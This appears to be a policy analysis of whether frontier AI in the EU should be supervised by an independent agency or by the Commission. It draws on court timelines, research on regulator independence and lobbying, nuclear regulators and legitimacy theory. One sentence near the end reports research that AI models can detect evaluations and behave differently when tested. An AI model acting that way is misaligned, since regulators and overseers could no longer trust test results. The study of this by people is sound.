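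The right to a jury covers punishment, so a regulator could still order a model off the market without a jury. The Constitution's guarantee of civil juries does not apply to the states, but California's attorney general still has to go to court to seek fines under the state's frontier AI law.

### How long would a challenge take?

Suppose the Commission orders Halden's newest model off the European market on 1 March 2027. Halden wants a judge to suspend the order quickly and the General Court to annul it later. The dates below assume each step takes as long as it did in a real case.

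| Step | Real case | Time taken | Date for Halden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden sues and asks for suspension | ByteDance, over a Digital Markets Act designation | 10 weeks | May 2027 |
| A judge rules on suspension | ByteDance | 12 weeks | August 2027 |
| Judgment on a fast track | ByteDance | 8 months after suing | January 2028 |
| Judgment at normal speed | Zalando | 26 months after suing | July 2029 |
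| Court of Justice rules on an appeal | Titanium dioxide | 32 months after the first judgment | March 2032 |

Even the normal speed may be optimistic. *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026) concerned a September 2023 decision involving iMessage. The General Court held its hearing in October 2025 and ruled in July 2026.

To get the order suspended, Halden must show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious, irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge also weighs Halden's interests against the public's. Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because money can compensate for them, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion would struggle to argue that they threaten its survival. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to show urgency and then lost the main case.

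Developers replace their leading models within months, so the ruling on suspension would settle most of what Halden cares about. If Halden lost that ruling in August 2027, the model would probably be obsolete before any judgment, even on the fast track. The Commission might then argue that Halden no longer had an interest in the case. Halden could answer that the Commission would apply the same test to Halden's next model.

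Winning a challenge would probably not bring compensation either, because the Commission pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT, and the courts later annulled that decision. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022.

The delay can hurt the public just as much. If the judge suspended the order, a dangerous model could stay on sale for its whole commercial life before the Commission won the case. If Halden had let people download the model, nobody could get the copies back.

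At an agency, Halden could get an expert ruling much sooner. The financial agencies' board has three months to decide an appeal, so a similar AI board could rule by August 2027. A General Court case as long as Zalando's would then end in about December 2029, and the filter would probably block any further appeal. But the chemicals board, which has no strict deadline, took two years over a dispute about triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient, and appeals to it automatically suspend the agency's decision. If an AI board worked the same way, a banned model could stay on the market until its developer had replaced it.

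Legislators could set a 30-day deadline for withdrawals and let the board suspend an order only after looking at the evidence. They could also let the regulator apply an order to later models with the same dangerous capability, so that a judgment in 2029 would still affect models on sale.

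## Does independence change how regulators enforce the law?

Independence probably improves enforcement a little, mainly when a regulator is independent in practice as well as on paper. Nobody has measured this for AI, because AI regulators are too new. The evidence comes from regulators of competition, banking, utilities and nuclear safety. Some of these regulators were lenient with companies even though politicians could not easily direct them.

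### Why governments give up control

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to IRAs*, asked why governments create independent regulators, not whether those regulators do a better job. He scored the formal independence of 33 regulators of electricity, telecoms, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven West European countries. His index runs from 0 to 1 and combines 21 features, such as how long the regulator's head serves and who can overturn its decisions.

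Regulators of prices and markets were more independent than regulators of health and safety. Gilardi attributes this to credibility. A company that builds a power station needs to believe the government will not force electricity prices down just before an election, and a promise is easier to believe if the government can no longer break it. Governments also gave regulators less independence in countries where many parties have to agree before policy can change, probably because promises are already harder to break there.

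AI regulation is mostly about safety, so on this evidence governments would feel less need for an independent regulator. But they may have a different credibility problem, that of convincing the public that they will not go easy on a national champion.

Gilardi's sample is small, agency officials supplied the answers, and the index can be misleading. Britain's medicines regulator scored 0.70, although it was an executive agency of the health department, while the country's financial regulator scored only 0.56.

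### Do more independent regulators do better work?

The most encouraging results are about competition authorities, which deal with cartels, mergers and abuses of market power. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared authorities in 30 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's formal independence based on its founding law, and measured quality using the star ratings that the trade journal Global Competition Review publishes every year.

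An authority that was average in every respect had a 20 percent chance of getting at least four stars out of five. If it moved into the top fifth for independence and nothing else changed, the chance rose to just over 40 percent. Adding 100 people had a smaller effect, even though half the observations were of authorities with fewer than 100 staff. Wider legal powers helped about as much as independence did. Duties to report to politicians did not help, and may have done some harm.

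Some agencies were exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office scored well below average for formal independence, but its rating rose to five stars. Mexico's authority had the highest independence score of all after a 2013 reform, but its rating stayed at three stars.

Koop and Hanretty left out competition offices inside ministries, such as the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department. They compared more independent agencies with less independent ones, so their results do not directly show whether the AI Office would do better outside the Commission.

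#### Reputation as a measure of quality

The star ratings mostly measure reputation. The journal surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities, and its staff then adjust the results. In one early survey, only about one in seven of the experts it had identified replied. Experts who already believe independent authorities are better may rate them more highly for that reason. The journal also gives authorities credit for taking on politically sensitive cases, which comes close to counting independence as part of quality.

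Reputation still has advantages over case counts as a measure of an authority's work. Counting cases would reward an authority for opening trivial ones, and it is hard to tell whether many cartel cases mean that the authority is good at detecting cartels or that it fails to deter them. Reputation also reflects the views of people who have read the authority's work because they argue against it in court.

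#### Which came first?

Even if the ratings are accurate, independence may not be the cause of better ones. A government may give more freedom to an authority that already does good work, or a capable civil service may produce both good laws and good regulators. Koop and Hanretty controlled for general government effectiveness, which addresses part of the problem. Comparing authorities before and after a reform would help, but the ratings hardly changed from year to year, so most of the information comes from differences between countries.

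The bias can also go the other way. Governments often make a regulator independent after it has failed badly, so new independence can coincide with a poor record.

#### Results in the economy

Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, used economic results from 27 EU countries between 1993 and 2009 rather than opinion surveys. He reasoned that if independent competition authorities were more credible, their countries should attract more foreign investment and have lower consumer prices. He counted countries without a separate authority as having zero independence, which let him compare countries with and without one, as Koop and Hanretty had not. Formal independence had no significant effect on either investment or prices.

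These measures are crude, though, because a cartel in one industry barely affects a national price index. Guidi himself suggests that the effect may be too small to detect. An AI regulator would be even harder to judge this way, because its main successes would come from preventing disasters.

A broader 2022 review by Koop and Jordana found, according to Bruegel, that studies of utilities and financial regulators report either a positive effect of independence on quality or no significant effect. This offers mild support for proposals to create an independent agency, but journals tend to favour positive findings over null ones, so the published studies may overstate the benefits of independence.

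### From the statute to the decision

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that the usual argument for independence depends on three steps. Formal independence has to produce actual independence, actual independence has to change the regulator's decisions, and the changed decisions have to improve results, but any of these steps can fail.

Formal independence may not change enforcement, since only actual independence mattered in Ma (2010), *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions*. A country's wider institutions also affected enforcement mainly through actual independence. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a country where politicians leave regulators alone probably also has honest courts and capable officials. Guidi tested only formal independence, so his result is consistent with Ma's but, contrary to what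 Bruegel suggests, does not confirm that actual independence works.

Hanretty and Koop used the careers of agency heads as an indication of actual independence, and found that legal protection made the heads less vulnerable when the government changed. But politicians can respond by being more careful about whom they appoint. A minister who cannot give a regulator orders has good reason to choose a leader who will do what the minister wants without being told. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2015) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. It found that the more independent a regulator was in law, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party.

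A party member does not necessarily obey the party, and Ennser-Jedenastik studied careers rather than decisions. Still, his results suggest that an AI agency's appointment rules matter as much as its protection against dismissal. A single government would find it harder to install an ally if several institutions helped choose the chair, as they do at AMLA.

### Lobbying by the companies

A regulator that is independent of politicians can still be influenced by the companies it supervises. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against American commercial and savings banks that lobbied. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lambert adds that each extra year of lobbying experience reduced the chance of a severe action by another 11.4 percent.

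An innocent explanation for this is that sound banks might lobby to show regulators that they are sound, since banks know more about their own finances than regulators do. However, Lambert found that the lobbying banks had a 12 percent higher risk of default than other banks and earned almost 50 percent less on their assets. He concludes that the results fit regulatory capture better, meaning that the regulators served the banks instead of the public, but he does not rule out the innocent explanation.

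Lambert also had to address whether some other difference between the banks explained the pattern. In his 2015 working paper, an earlier version with data for 1999 to 2012, he used a bank's distance from Washington to help separate the effect of lobbying from that of the bank's condition. Distance makes lobbying more expensive and should have little to do with whether a bank is well run. The method is reasonable but not conclusive, and he could count only the lobbying that banks had to disclose.

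Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2023), in *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, argue that lobbying affects enforcement by giving regulators information. They studied 173 large American bank holding companies and their subsidiaries. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions only where the parent company was well governed, and with more where it was badly governed. If lobbying simply bought favours, they argue, it should have worked for the badly governed banks too. But they could not observe a bank's ability to manage risk, so they used good governance as a proxy.

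#### What a lower risk of punishment does

Their paper also includes a model that shows why the chance of enforcement matters. A company breaks a rule if its gain from doing so is at least

(1 − λ) × p × T

Here T is a company's loss from being punished, and p is the chance that an investigation finds usable evidence against a guilty company. An innocent company also has a λp risk of being punished, which slightly weakens the reason to obey.

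Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer, faces a fine of €600 million, p is 20 percent and λ is 0.1. Halden will obey unless breaking the rule is worth at least €108 million. If lobbying reduced p by 44.7 percent, the figure Lambert found for enforcement actions against banks, the threshold would fall to about €60 million. Violations worth between €60 million and €108 million would then become profitable, even though the maximum fine had not changed.

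#### Independent from whom?

Lambert's study, which Bruegel cites as evidence that political interference distorts enforcement, is better evidence of industry influence. The effect appeared at all three federal bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, which has more legal independence than almost any other American agency. It was strongest at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury. This might mean that being close to a ministry makes a regulator more lenient, but the bureau also depends on fees from the banks it supervises, some of which can leave by switching to a state charter.

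A 2018 study by Fidrmuc and colleagues, cited by Bruegel, found that American authorities were less likely to challenge a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand. In 2020 Mehta and colleagues found that authorities treated mergers more favourably in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing competition policy. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal authorities that review mergers, was legally independent of the president at the time, but Congress still controlled its budget and could call its leaders to hearings.

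If the EU moved AI supervision out of the Commission, it would remove one route for political pressure, but developers could still lobby the new agency.

### Two nuclear regulators

Nuclear safety is a closer parallel to advanced AI than banking is. There are only a few companies, the technology is difficult, accidents are rare but can be terrible, and the state often wants the industry to grow.

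#### Japan before and after Fukushima

Until 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station and cut off the electricity that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down.

The commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident called it man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulators had not made TEPCO fix this weakness.

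Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission was also part of the problem, even though it sat outside the ministry and was supposed to provide a second check. In the early 1990s, the commission considered whether nuclear stations should prepare for a long blackout, and it asked the power companies to help explain why the stations did not need to.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the Authority makes its own decisions, although it is formally attached to the environment ministry. The law restricts its staff from moving back to departments that promote nuclear power. The Authority required every reactor to meet new safety standards before restarting. By the end of 2024, 14 had restarted, compared with 54 in service before the accident. In November 2024 the Authority refused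 to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath.

The old agency seems unlikely to have made that decision. But independence came with stricter rules, and soon after the public had watched three reactors melt down, so nobody can say how much of the change independence caused. Courts and local governments also kept some reactors closed.

The AI Office, like Japan's old agency, is in a department that promotes the industry it regulates. The Japanese case is a good argument for separating promotion from regulation, but also a warning that separation achieves little if the new regulator keeps asking the companies which risks it should worry about.

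#### The American commission that critics call too strict

The United States separated the promotion and regulation of nuclear power much earlier, in 1974, when Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the promotional work later went to the Department of Energy.

At first the split changed less than Congress had hoped. Much of the new commission's staff came from the old one. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived. Lambert's working paper cites a 2005 study by Gordon and Hafer that linked political connections to weaker enforcement by the commission.

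Today critics usually accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of too much caution rather than too little. Ro Khanna wants an AI regulator modelled on it, but many people in technology regard it as the agency that killed nuclear power. President Trump complained in a May 2025 order that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. A safety regulator might plausibly be too cautious because it gets the blame for an accident but no credit for cheap electricity, and because separation from those who promote nuclear power means it hears less about the drawbacks of its caution.

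The commission's defenders reply that the reactors went unbuilt for other reasons. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Power companies were cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident. Companies also failed to complete most of the 14 large reactors, at eight sites, that the commission licensed between 2012 and 2018. They finished two, abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion, and did not build the other ten.

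This is a good reply to the claim that the commission refuses everything, but it doesn't show that the commission is harmless, because its slow reviews and demanding rules add to the costs that make companies give up. In 2024 Congress told it to work more efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Legislators who worry about an overcautious AI regulator could write a similar duty into its founding law without putting it in a department that promotes AI.

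### Would an agency be harder to threaten?

The studies of banks and mergers concern domestic pressure. European regulators of American technology companies also face pressure from a foreign government. Bruegel regards this foreign pressure as one of the main reasons for independence.

The Commission has given in before. According to Bruegel, it suspended work on an EU digital levy in 2021 under American pressure. In 2024 it dropped a plan to protect certified cloud services from foreign legal interference, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts. In December 2025 the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, after Trump had threatened European companies including the AI developer Mistral. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, has called the American approach blackmail.

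However, the levy and the cloud plan were proposals for new rules, which an independent enforcement agency would not have controlled. A competition case against Google is more relevant. In September 2025 the Commission reportedly delayed a fine because its trade commissioner objected, then imposed €2.95 billion a few days later. An independent agency would not have had a trade commissioner among its decision-makers.

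#### The retaliation game

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an agency might better resist US pressure. The EU decides whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the US decides whether to impose a tariff. If the EU enforces the rules, it gains B and the US loses L. A tariff starts a trade war that hurts both sides. Bruegel assumes that B is larger than L and that the EU would lose more than B in a trade war.

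Suppose B is 3, L is 2, and a trade war costs the EU 5 and the US 4. The four possible outcomes are:

| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The argument then has three steps:

1. Without threats, the EU enforces, because this leaves it 3 better off whatever the US does. The US imposes no tariff, because a tariff always costs it 4. The EU ends up with 3 and the US with −2.
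2. Now the US commits itself to a tariff whenever the EU enforces, even though the tariff hurts Americans too. If the Commission believes the threat, it has to choose between −2 and 0, so it gives in. The US gets 0 instead of −2 without having to impose anything.
3. Finally, the EU gives enforcement to an agency that applies the law regardless of trade. The bottom row of the table disappears, since the Commission can no longer offer to drop a case. The US has to choose between −6 and −2, so it imposes no tariff, and the EU gets its 3 back.

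The agency works like a safe that the shop assistant cannot open. A robber who knows this and cares about the consequences has no reason to threaten the assistant.

#### When the threat is real

The argument depends on the US changing its mind in the third step. If the tariff is automatic, it follows when the agency enforces the law, and the EU gets −2. The Commission would have given in, leaving the EU with 0, so delegation makes the EU worse off by 2.

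Usually nobody knows in advance whether a threat is serious. With these numbers, delegation gives the EU an expected payoff of 3 minus 5 times the probability of a tariff, which beats giving in as long as the probability is below 60 percent. More generally, delegation is better when the probability is lower than B divided by the cost of the trade war to the EU. This condition is easier to meet when the case is important and the tariff would be small.

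Bruegel argues that the US could not keep up such retaliation for long, because it would be stuck with its own worst outcome, but also notes that the second Trump administration has imposed tariffs that hurt American industry. The Supreme Court later ruled, in February 2026, that the president needed Congress's authorisation for tariffs of that kind, though the president can still retaliate against foreign acts that the US considers discriminatory.

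The US could also put pressure on the Parliament and the Council. An agency cannot drop a case to please a foreign government, but these legislators can rewrite the law that the agency enforces, and they can do it quickly. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and it was in force by July 2026. With the numbers above, a tariff costs the US 4 and each case that Europe drops saves it 2. If one tariff led legislators to weaken the law, the US would recover the cost of the tariff once Europe had dropped two cases.

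Changing a law is still harder than delaying a fine. It takes a majority in the Parliament and the support of most governments, and much of it happens in public. Delegation would therefore make foreign pressure harder to exert and more visible, but would not end it. If the pressure succeeded, the EU could lose the rule itself, not just its enforcement in one case.

#### Ofcom and X

In January 2026, Ofcom, Britain's independent communications regulator, opened an investigation of the social network X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of women and children. The US State Department threatened retaliation. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government has no control over Ofcom's investigations or fines.

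The threat did not stop the case. Within days X restricted Grok's image tools, and Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open.

This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. British ministers had publicly urged Ofcom to act fast, so they might not have given in to pressure even if they had been in charge. The European Commission also resisted, although it is not independent in this sense. It had fined X €120 million the month before, and it opened its own investigation into Grok that January. A better test would be a case that the government wanted to drop but the regulator did not.

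### How much of this applies to AI?

Competition authorities regulate companies in every industry, so no single group of companies has much influence over them. An AI agency would deal with the same developers, perhaps 15 of them, year after year. Koop and Hanretty warn that regulators overseeing only one industry are much more likely to be captured, and that studies of them may also need to measure independence from the industry. Their finding that independence improves the quality of regulators' decisions therefore probably overstates the benefit for AI.

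The banking studies may also understate the problem for AI, because unequal treatment could be harder to detect. American bank examiners rate every bank on the same scale, which covers areas such as capital and management, and researchers can use comparable financial data to check whether regulators treat equally weak banks equally. AI has no such scale yet, so if a regulator accepted a poor safety plan from one developer and rejected a similar plan from another, outsiders might never notice.

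Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else. A regulator has to listen to them, and much of what they tell it will be true and useful. This makes Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel's explanation of lobbying more plausible for AI than for banking, but it also makes capture easier to hide, since a developer can use a meeting about a test result to explain away a problem. A regulator that can run its own tests depends less on what developers tell it.

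Staff will move between the regulator and the companies, because few other employers need their skills. The evidence from banking is mixed. In the 2015 working paper, Lambert found that lobbyists who had held public jobs were better at preventing enforcement actions. But he also cites Shive and Forster, who found in 2014 that financial companies that hired people from a regulator were more likely to later face action from that regulator. A long ban on such moves might do more harm than good if it discouraged good engineers from joining the regulator.

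The research on utilities is the least useful for AI. Independence helps with utilities partly because investors fear that governments will be too harsh on companies that have already built expensive infrastructure. With AI, the more common fear is that governments will be too lenient, to attract investment or to avoid a dispute with the US government.

Koop and Hanretty found that more staff and stronger legal powers also improved competition authorities, and the EU could give the AI Office both while leaving it in the Commission. Whichever body supervises AI could also make its own leniency easier to study by publishing how many credible leads it dropped, how long each case took, and how often its leaders overruled the staff who ran the tests.

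## Can an agency that voters cannot direct be legitimate?

An agency that voters cannot direct has a good claim to measure what AI models can do and to apply limits that elected politicians have set, but a much weaker claim to decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept. These jobs overlap in practice, so the agency would have to explain its decisions, and politicians would need a way to overrule it publicly.

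People can accept that a regulator is competent and still deny that it has the right to decide for them, so evidence that independence improves enforcement does not settle whether an independent agency is legitimate.

### The case for handing over power

Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, traces the case for unelected regulators to a weakness of elections. Politicians hold power for a few years and cannot bind their successors, so they have little reason to pursue policies whose benefits come after the next election, and nobody fully believes their long-term promises. An independent regulator makes such promises more believable. Between 1907 and 1922, for example, nearly thirty American states moved utility regulation from cities to new state commissions. Some historians think the states did this to reassure investors, which fits Gilardi's explanation of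 why governments delegate.

Majone doubts that expertise alone explains delegation, because politicians write very detailed tax laws and can hire experts. The same argument applies to AI, since the Commission could hire more engineers itself.

He also warns that politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. The agency has to earn its own by pursuing a narrow goal set by law, giving reasons for its decisions, listening to the public and accepting review by courts. A narrow goal lets people judge the agency by its results. If an AI agency's only task were to prevent large-scale harm, people could see when it failed. If it also had to promote innovation and defend European sovereignty, it could justify almost any decision by citing one of these goals.

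### When voters do better with officials they cannot remove

In *The Politician and the Judge*, Maskin and Tirole use a simple model to ask when the public should decide for itself, when it should elect someone to decide, and when it should leave the decision to an official it cannot remove. The model has two successive decisions, each between a popular option and an unpopular one. Officials know which option is better for the public, but voters can only guess. A politician who badly wants re-election chooses the popular option even when it is wrong, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. An official who faces no election follows her own preferences, which helps the public only if she shares its interests.

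Suppose that 80 percent of officials share the public's interests and the rest want the opposite. Each correct decision is worth one point, and voters do not learn before the election whether the first decision was correct. The expected scores are:

| Who decides | Popular option is right 60% of the time | Popular option is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A politician who panders | 1.4 | 1.7 |
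| An official voters cannot remove | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The politician panders only on the first decision, because no election follows the second. The unelected official does best on obscure questions, such as whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, while the public does best on familiar ones. Maskin and Tirole count matters of basic values as familiar, so the public or its representatives would probably be better placed to decide how much danger to accept in return for better medicines.

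"The Politician and the Judge" (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) favours unaccountable officials when information is hard to gather and mistakes take a long time to show. Both are true of AI safety. But the paper concludes that elected politicians should take the most important decisions, because a politician facing one is likely to care more about getting it right than about keeping her job. Whether to release a model that might cause a catastrophe is both highly technical and extremely important, so the theory supports giving the decision to an independent agency and also supports giving it to elected politicians.

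There is some evidence that elections change what regulators do. Maskin and Tirole cite a study by Besley and Coate, who found that household electricity is cheaper in American states that elect their utility regulators. This could mean that elected regulators serve the public better, or that they please current customers with low prices that leave too little investment for future power stations.

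The model leaves out lobbying, which could change the result. If pressure from developers reduced the share of officials who put the public first from 80 to 60 percent, all three scores in the middle column would be 1.2, and the unaccountable official would have no advantage.

### Results, participation and procedure

Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* distinguishes three sources of legitimacy. Output legitimacy comes from good results for the people, and input legitimacy from their participation. Schmidt adds "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how well the process between participation and results works, including whether it is transparent, accountable and open to different interests.

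An AI safety agency would have trouble relying on results for legitimacy, because the public could not easily tell whether a year without a disaster was due to good regulation or luck. Participation would also be weak, since nobody votes for the agency's leaders. The agency would therefore depend heavily on good procedure. But Schmidt argues in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) that good procedure, although indispensable, cannot replace results or participation. If an agency carefully documented its decision to accept a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, people could still object that they never agreed to the risk.

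### Winners and losers

The best-known objection to Majone is that some regulatory decisions leave people worse off. Follesdal and Hix write in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* that Majone sees regulation as fixing market failures in ways that benefit some people and harm nobody. If that were true, experts could look for the best solution, and a majority vote would only let the majority take from the minority.

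Follesdal and Hix accept the argument for decisions of that kind but think few EU policies fit the description. They place policies on a scale that starts at the technical end with court rulings and product safety standards, which have few correct answers. Interest rates and competition policy come next, then market rules such as limits on factory emissions, and finally spending such as farm subsidies, where one group's gain is plainly another's loss. The further a policy is from the technical end, the more it needs decision-makers who can lose office over it.

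They also argue that good decisions today are not enough, because a benevolent ruler may have a much worse successor. Citizens need a dependable way to correct their rulers and an opposition that offers alternatives, since people form many of their political views by hearing parties argue. This seems especially relevant to AI because few voters have thought about how much risk they would accept from a powerful model. An agency therefore cannot simply look up what the public wants.

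Andrew Moravcsik, another defender of the EU's institutions, replies that officials shielded from elections may represent ordinary people better, because small, well-organised groups can capture elections more easily than they can capture courts or regulators. Follesdal and Hix answer that regulators hear mostly from the companies they regulate. The research on bank lobbying supports their claim.

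Their objection does not rule out every decision that creates losers. Higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers, but most economists still want central banks to be independent. The size of the losses matters more, as does whether a law has already settled who should bear them.

### Which decisions about AI are technical?

Testing whether a model made by Halden, the imaginary developer, can break into a network is technical work that other experts can repeat and correct. Deciding how much danger to accept is not technical, and more testing could not settle a disagreement about it. Suppose the agency somehow worked out that Halden's model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people. On average this is one death every ten years, and the same model might help hospitals save far more lives. Some people would release it, while others would refuse to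 risk a thousand lives, particularly if the people at risk were not the ones who benefited.

Delaying a useful model raises the same difficulty. If the agency held back Halden's model for six months, hospitals and software companies would have to wait and Halden's rivals would gain. Even the agency's work plan would involve value judgements, because staff who test for cyberattacks cannot look for discrimination at the same time.

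AI companies now make many of these choices. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that elected representatives, regulators and experts historically set the limits for safety-critical systems in the United States, whereas AI developers now set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer had not stated how much risk it would tolerate, and found no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators about this. An agency seems to have a much stronger claim to set limits than a company does, though a weaker one than a parliament. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51 and 78 percent of experts agreed that third parties should set risk thresholds.

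### Splitting the decision

Under the Meroni doctrine, an agency would be legally safer if it applied risk limits that others had set. If legislators set them, the value judgement would also stay with elected politicians. Regulators can work with explicit limits, as they do in nuclear safety. British inspectors use published targets, under which the yearly risk that an accident kills any one person outside the site should be at most 1 in 10,000 and ideally below 1 in a million. But the safety regulator, not Parliament, set those targets.

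For AI, the split breaks down in several places. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. A legislature could ban models that help an amateur make a pathogen, but someone would still have to decide how much help counts.

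Developers often measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists, but they disagree about the baseline. If each new model is allowed to be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, ten releases could make the danger about 2.6 times as great. Legislators would therefore have to fix the baseline as well as the limit.

The agency must also decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Let D be the cost of holding back a safe model, H the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. Blocking the release is better on average if

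p > D / (D + H)

If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the agency should block a model once the chance of danger exceeds 1 percent. If it would do nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10 percent. Choosing a standard of proof therefore means judging how much worse a disaster is than a delay. Legislators could write that standard into the law, but they rarely think of it as a political choice.

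The agency would have to judge how far to trust even a reassuring test result. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so a model might stay under the limit in the laboratory and exceed it afterwards.

The split is still worth making. The AI Act already has a procedure that could help keep limits up to date. The Commission can change the computing threshold, but either the Parliament or the Council can object to a change or revoke the Commission's power to make them. Risk limits could follow the same procedure, with the agency drafting them. Legislators would probably approve most drafts without fully understanding them, but they would have to take responsibility for the result.

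### Overruling the agency in public

Majone accepts that some regulatory decisions have large effects outside the agency's own field, and he thinks only elected politicians should resolve the resulting conflicts of values. Overruling the agency should be hard enough that it stays independent, but not so hard that the public loses control.

He suggests German merger control as an example. If the Federal Cartel Office blocks a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it because of its benefits to the wider economy. The minister must first obtain an opinion from a separate expert body, the Monopolies Commission. In 2016 the minister, Sigmar Gabriel, let the supermarket chain Edeka buy a rival, and the head of the Monopolies Commission resigned in protest. Ministers rarely use this power, partly because the public can see when they do.

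An AI law could give the Commission, say, 30 days to overrule the agency, provided it first publishes the agency's findings and a separate opinion from the scientific panel. Foreign governments could then lobby the Commission again, so overruling the agency should be politically difficult. It should also be harder for the Commission to allow a release the agency opposes than to block one it supports, because a release may be impossible to undo.

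Politicians could also change the law. Majone contrasts Germany's central bank before the euro, whose independence rested on an ordinary law, with the European Central Bank, whose status governments can generally change only by unanimously amending the EU Treaties. An AI agency would rest on an ordinary law, as the German bank did, so politicians could threaten it more easily, but it would also be easier to justify.

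### How the EU holds agencies to account

Rost uses a useful test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: someone must be able to find out what an official did, make the official explain it, and impose consequences. The EU's instruments provide for the first two fairly well.

The Parliament can call an agency's head to a hearing, and at ESMA and AMLA it also has a say in who becomes chair.

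Each year the Parliament also decides whether to approve how the Commission and most agencies carried out their budgets, a step known as discharge. In October 2022 it refused discharge to the border agency Frontex for 2020, partly over its handling of alleged violations of migrants' rights. Frontex's director had already resigned. A refusal has no automatic legal effect, but it attracts attention. An agency funded entirely by fees can escape this check. The EU's trade mark office, for example, gets its discharge from its own budget committee. Legislators who want developers to fund an AI agency should therefore still require the Parliament to vote on its discharge.

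The European Court of Auditors examines agencies' accounts and can also check whether their spending achieved its purpose. It could report how many models an AI agency tested and how much the tests cost, but it would struggle to judge whether the agency had assessed a risk correctly.

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration but cannot force anyone to follow her recommendations. In 2020 she found that the European Banking Authority should not have let its executive director leave to run a financial lobby group. The authority tightened its rules, but the director kept his new job.

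Majone regards a duty to give reasons as the simplest and most effective instrument, because judges, journalists and other experts can then check the reasoning. But a full explanation of a decision about AI might tell criminals how to misuse a model. Banking supervision partly addresses this kind of problem by letting the European Central Bank's top supervisor discuss confidential matters behind closed doors with a few senior members of the European Parliament. An AI agency could do the same, provided those members had advisers who understood the tests. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that delegation works because those who hand over power can monitor its use, assess the results and take it back.

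### Is the Commission more accountable?

The EU has no elected minister for AI, although critics often compare agencies with elected ministers. National governments nominate the commissioners and the Parliament approves them as a group. Follesdal and Hix complain that European elections do not offer voters an opposition ready to govern. Since 2014 the European parties have named candidates for Commission president, but in 2019 the governments chose Ursula von der Leyen, who was not one of those candidates.

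The Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, and needs two thirds of the votes cast. The threat of dismissal can work in a scandal. Jacques Santer's Commission resigned in March 1999, after independent experts reported mismanagement, because it expected to lose a dismissal vote. But the Parliament would hardly remove 27 commissioners because one of them mishandled Halden's case. It can ask the president to drop a single commissioner, but the president can refuse.

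The European Parliament can also investigate. Bruegel notes that its Socialists and Democrats group reportedly asked in November 2025 for a formal inquiry into whether the Commission had failed to enforce the Digital Services Act. Parliament could examine an agency in much the same way, and the agency's chair could not blame a weak decision on trade policy or the views of 26 colleagues, as a commissioner could. Majone observes that commissioners' need for a majority has made regulatory decisions inconsistent, and that many commissioners expect to return to national politics.

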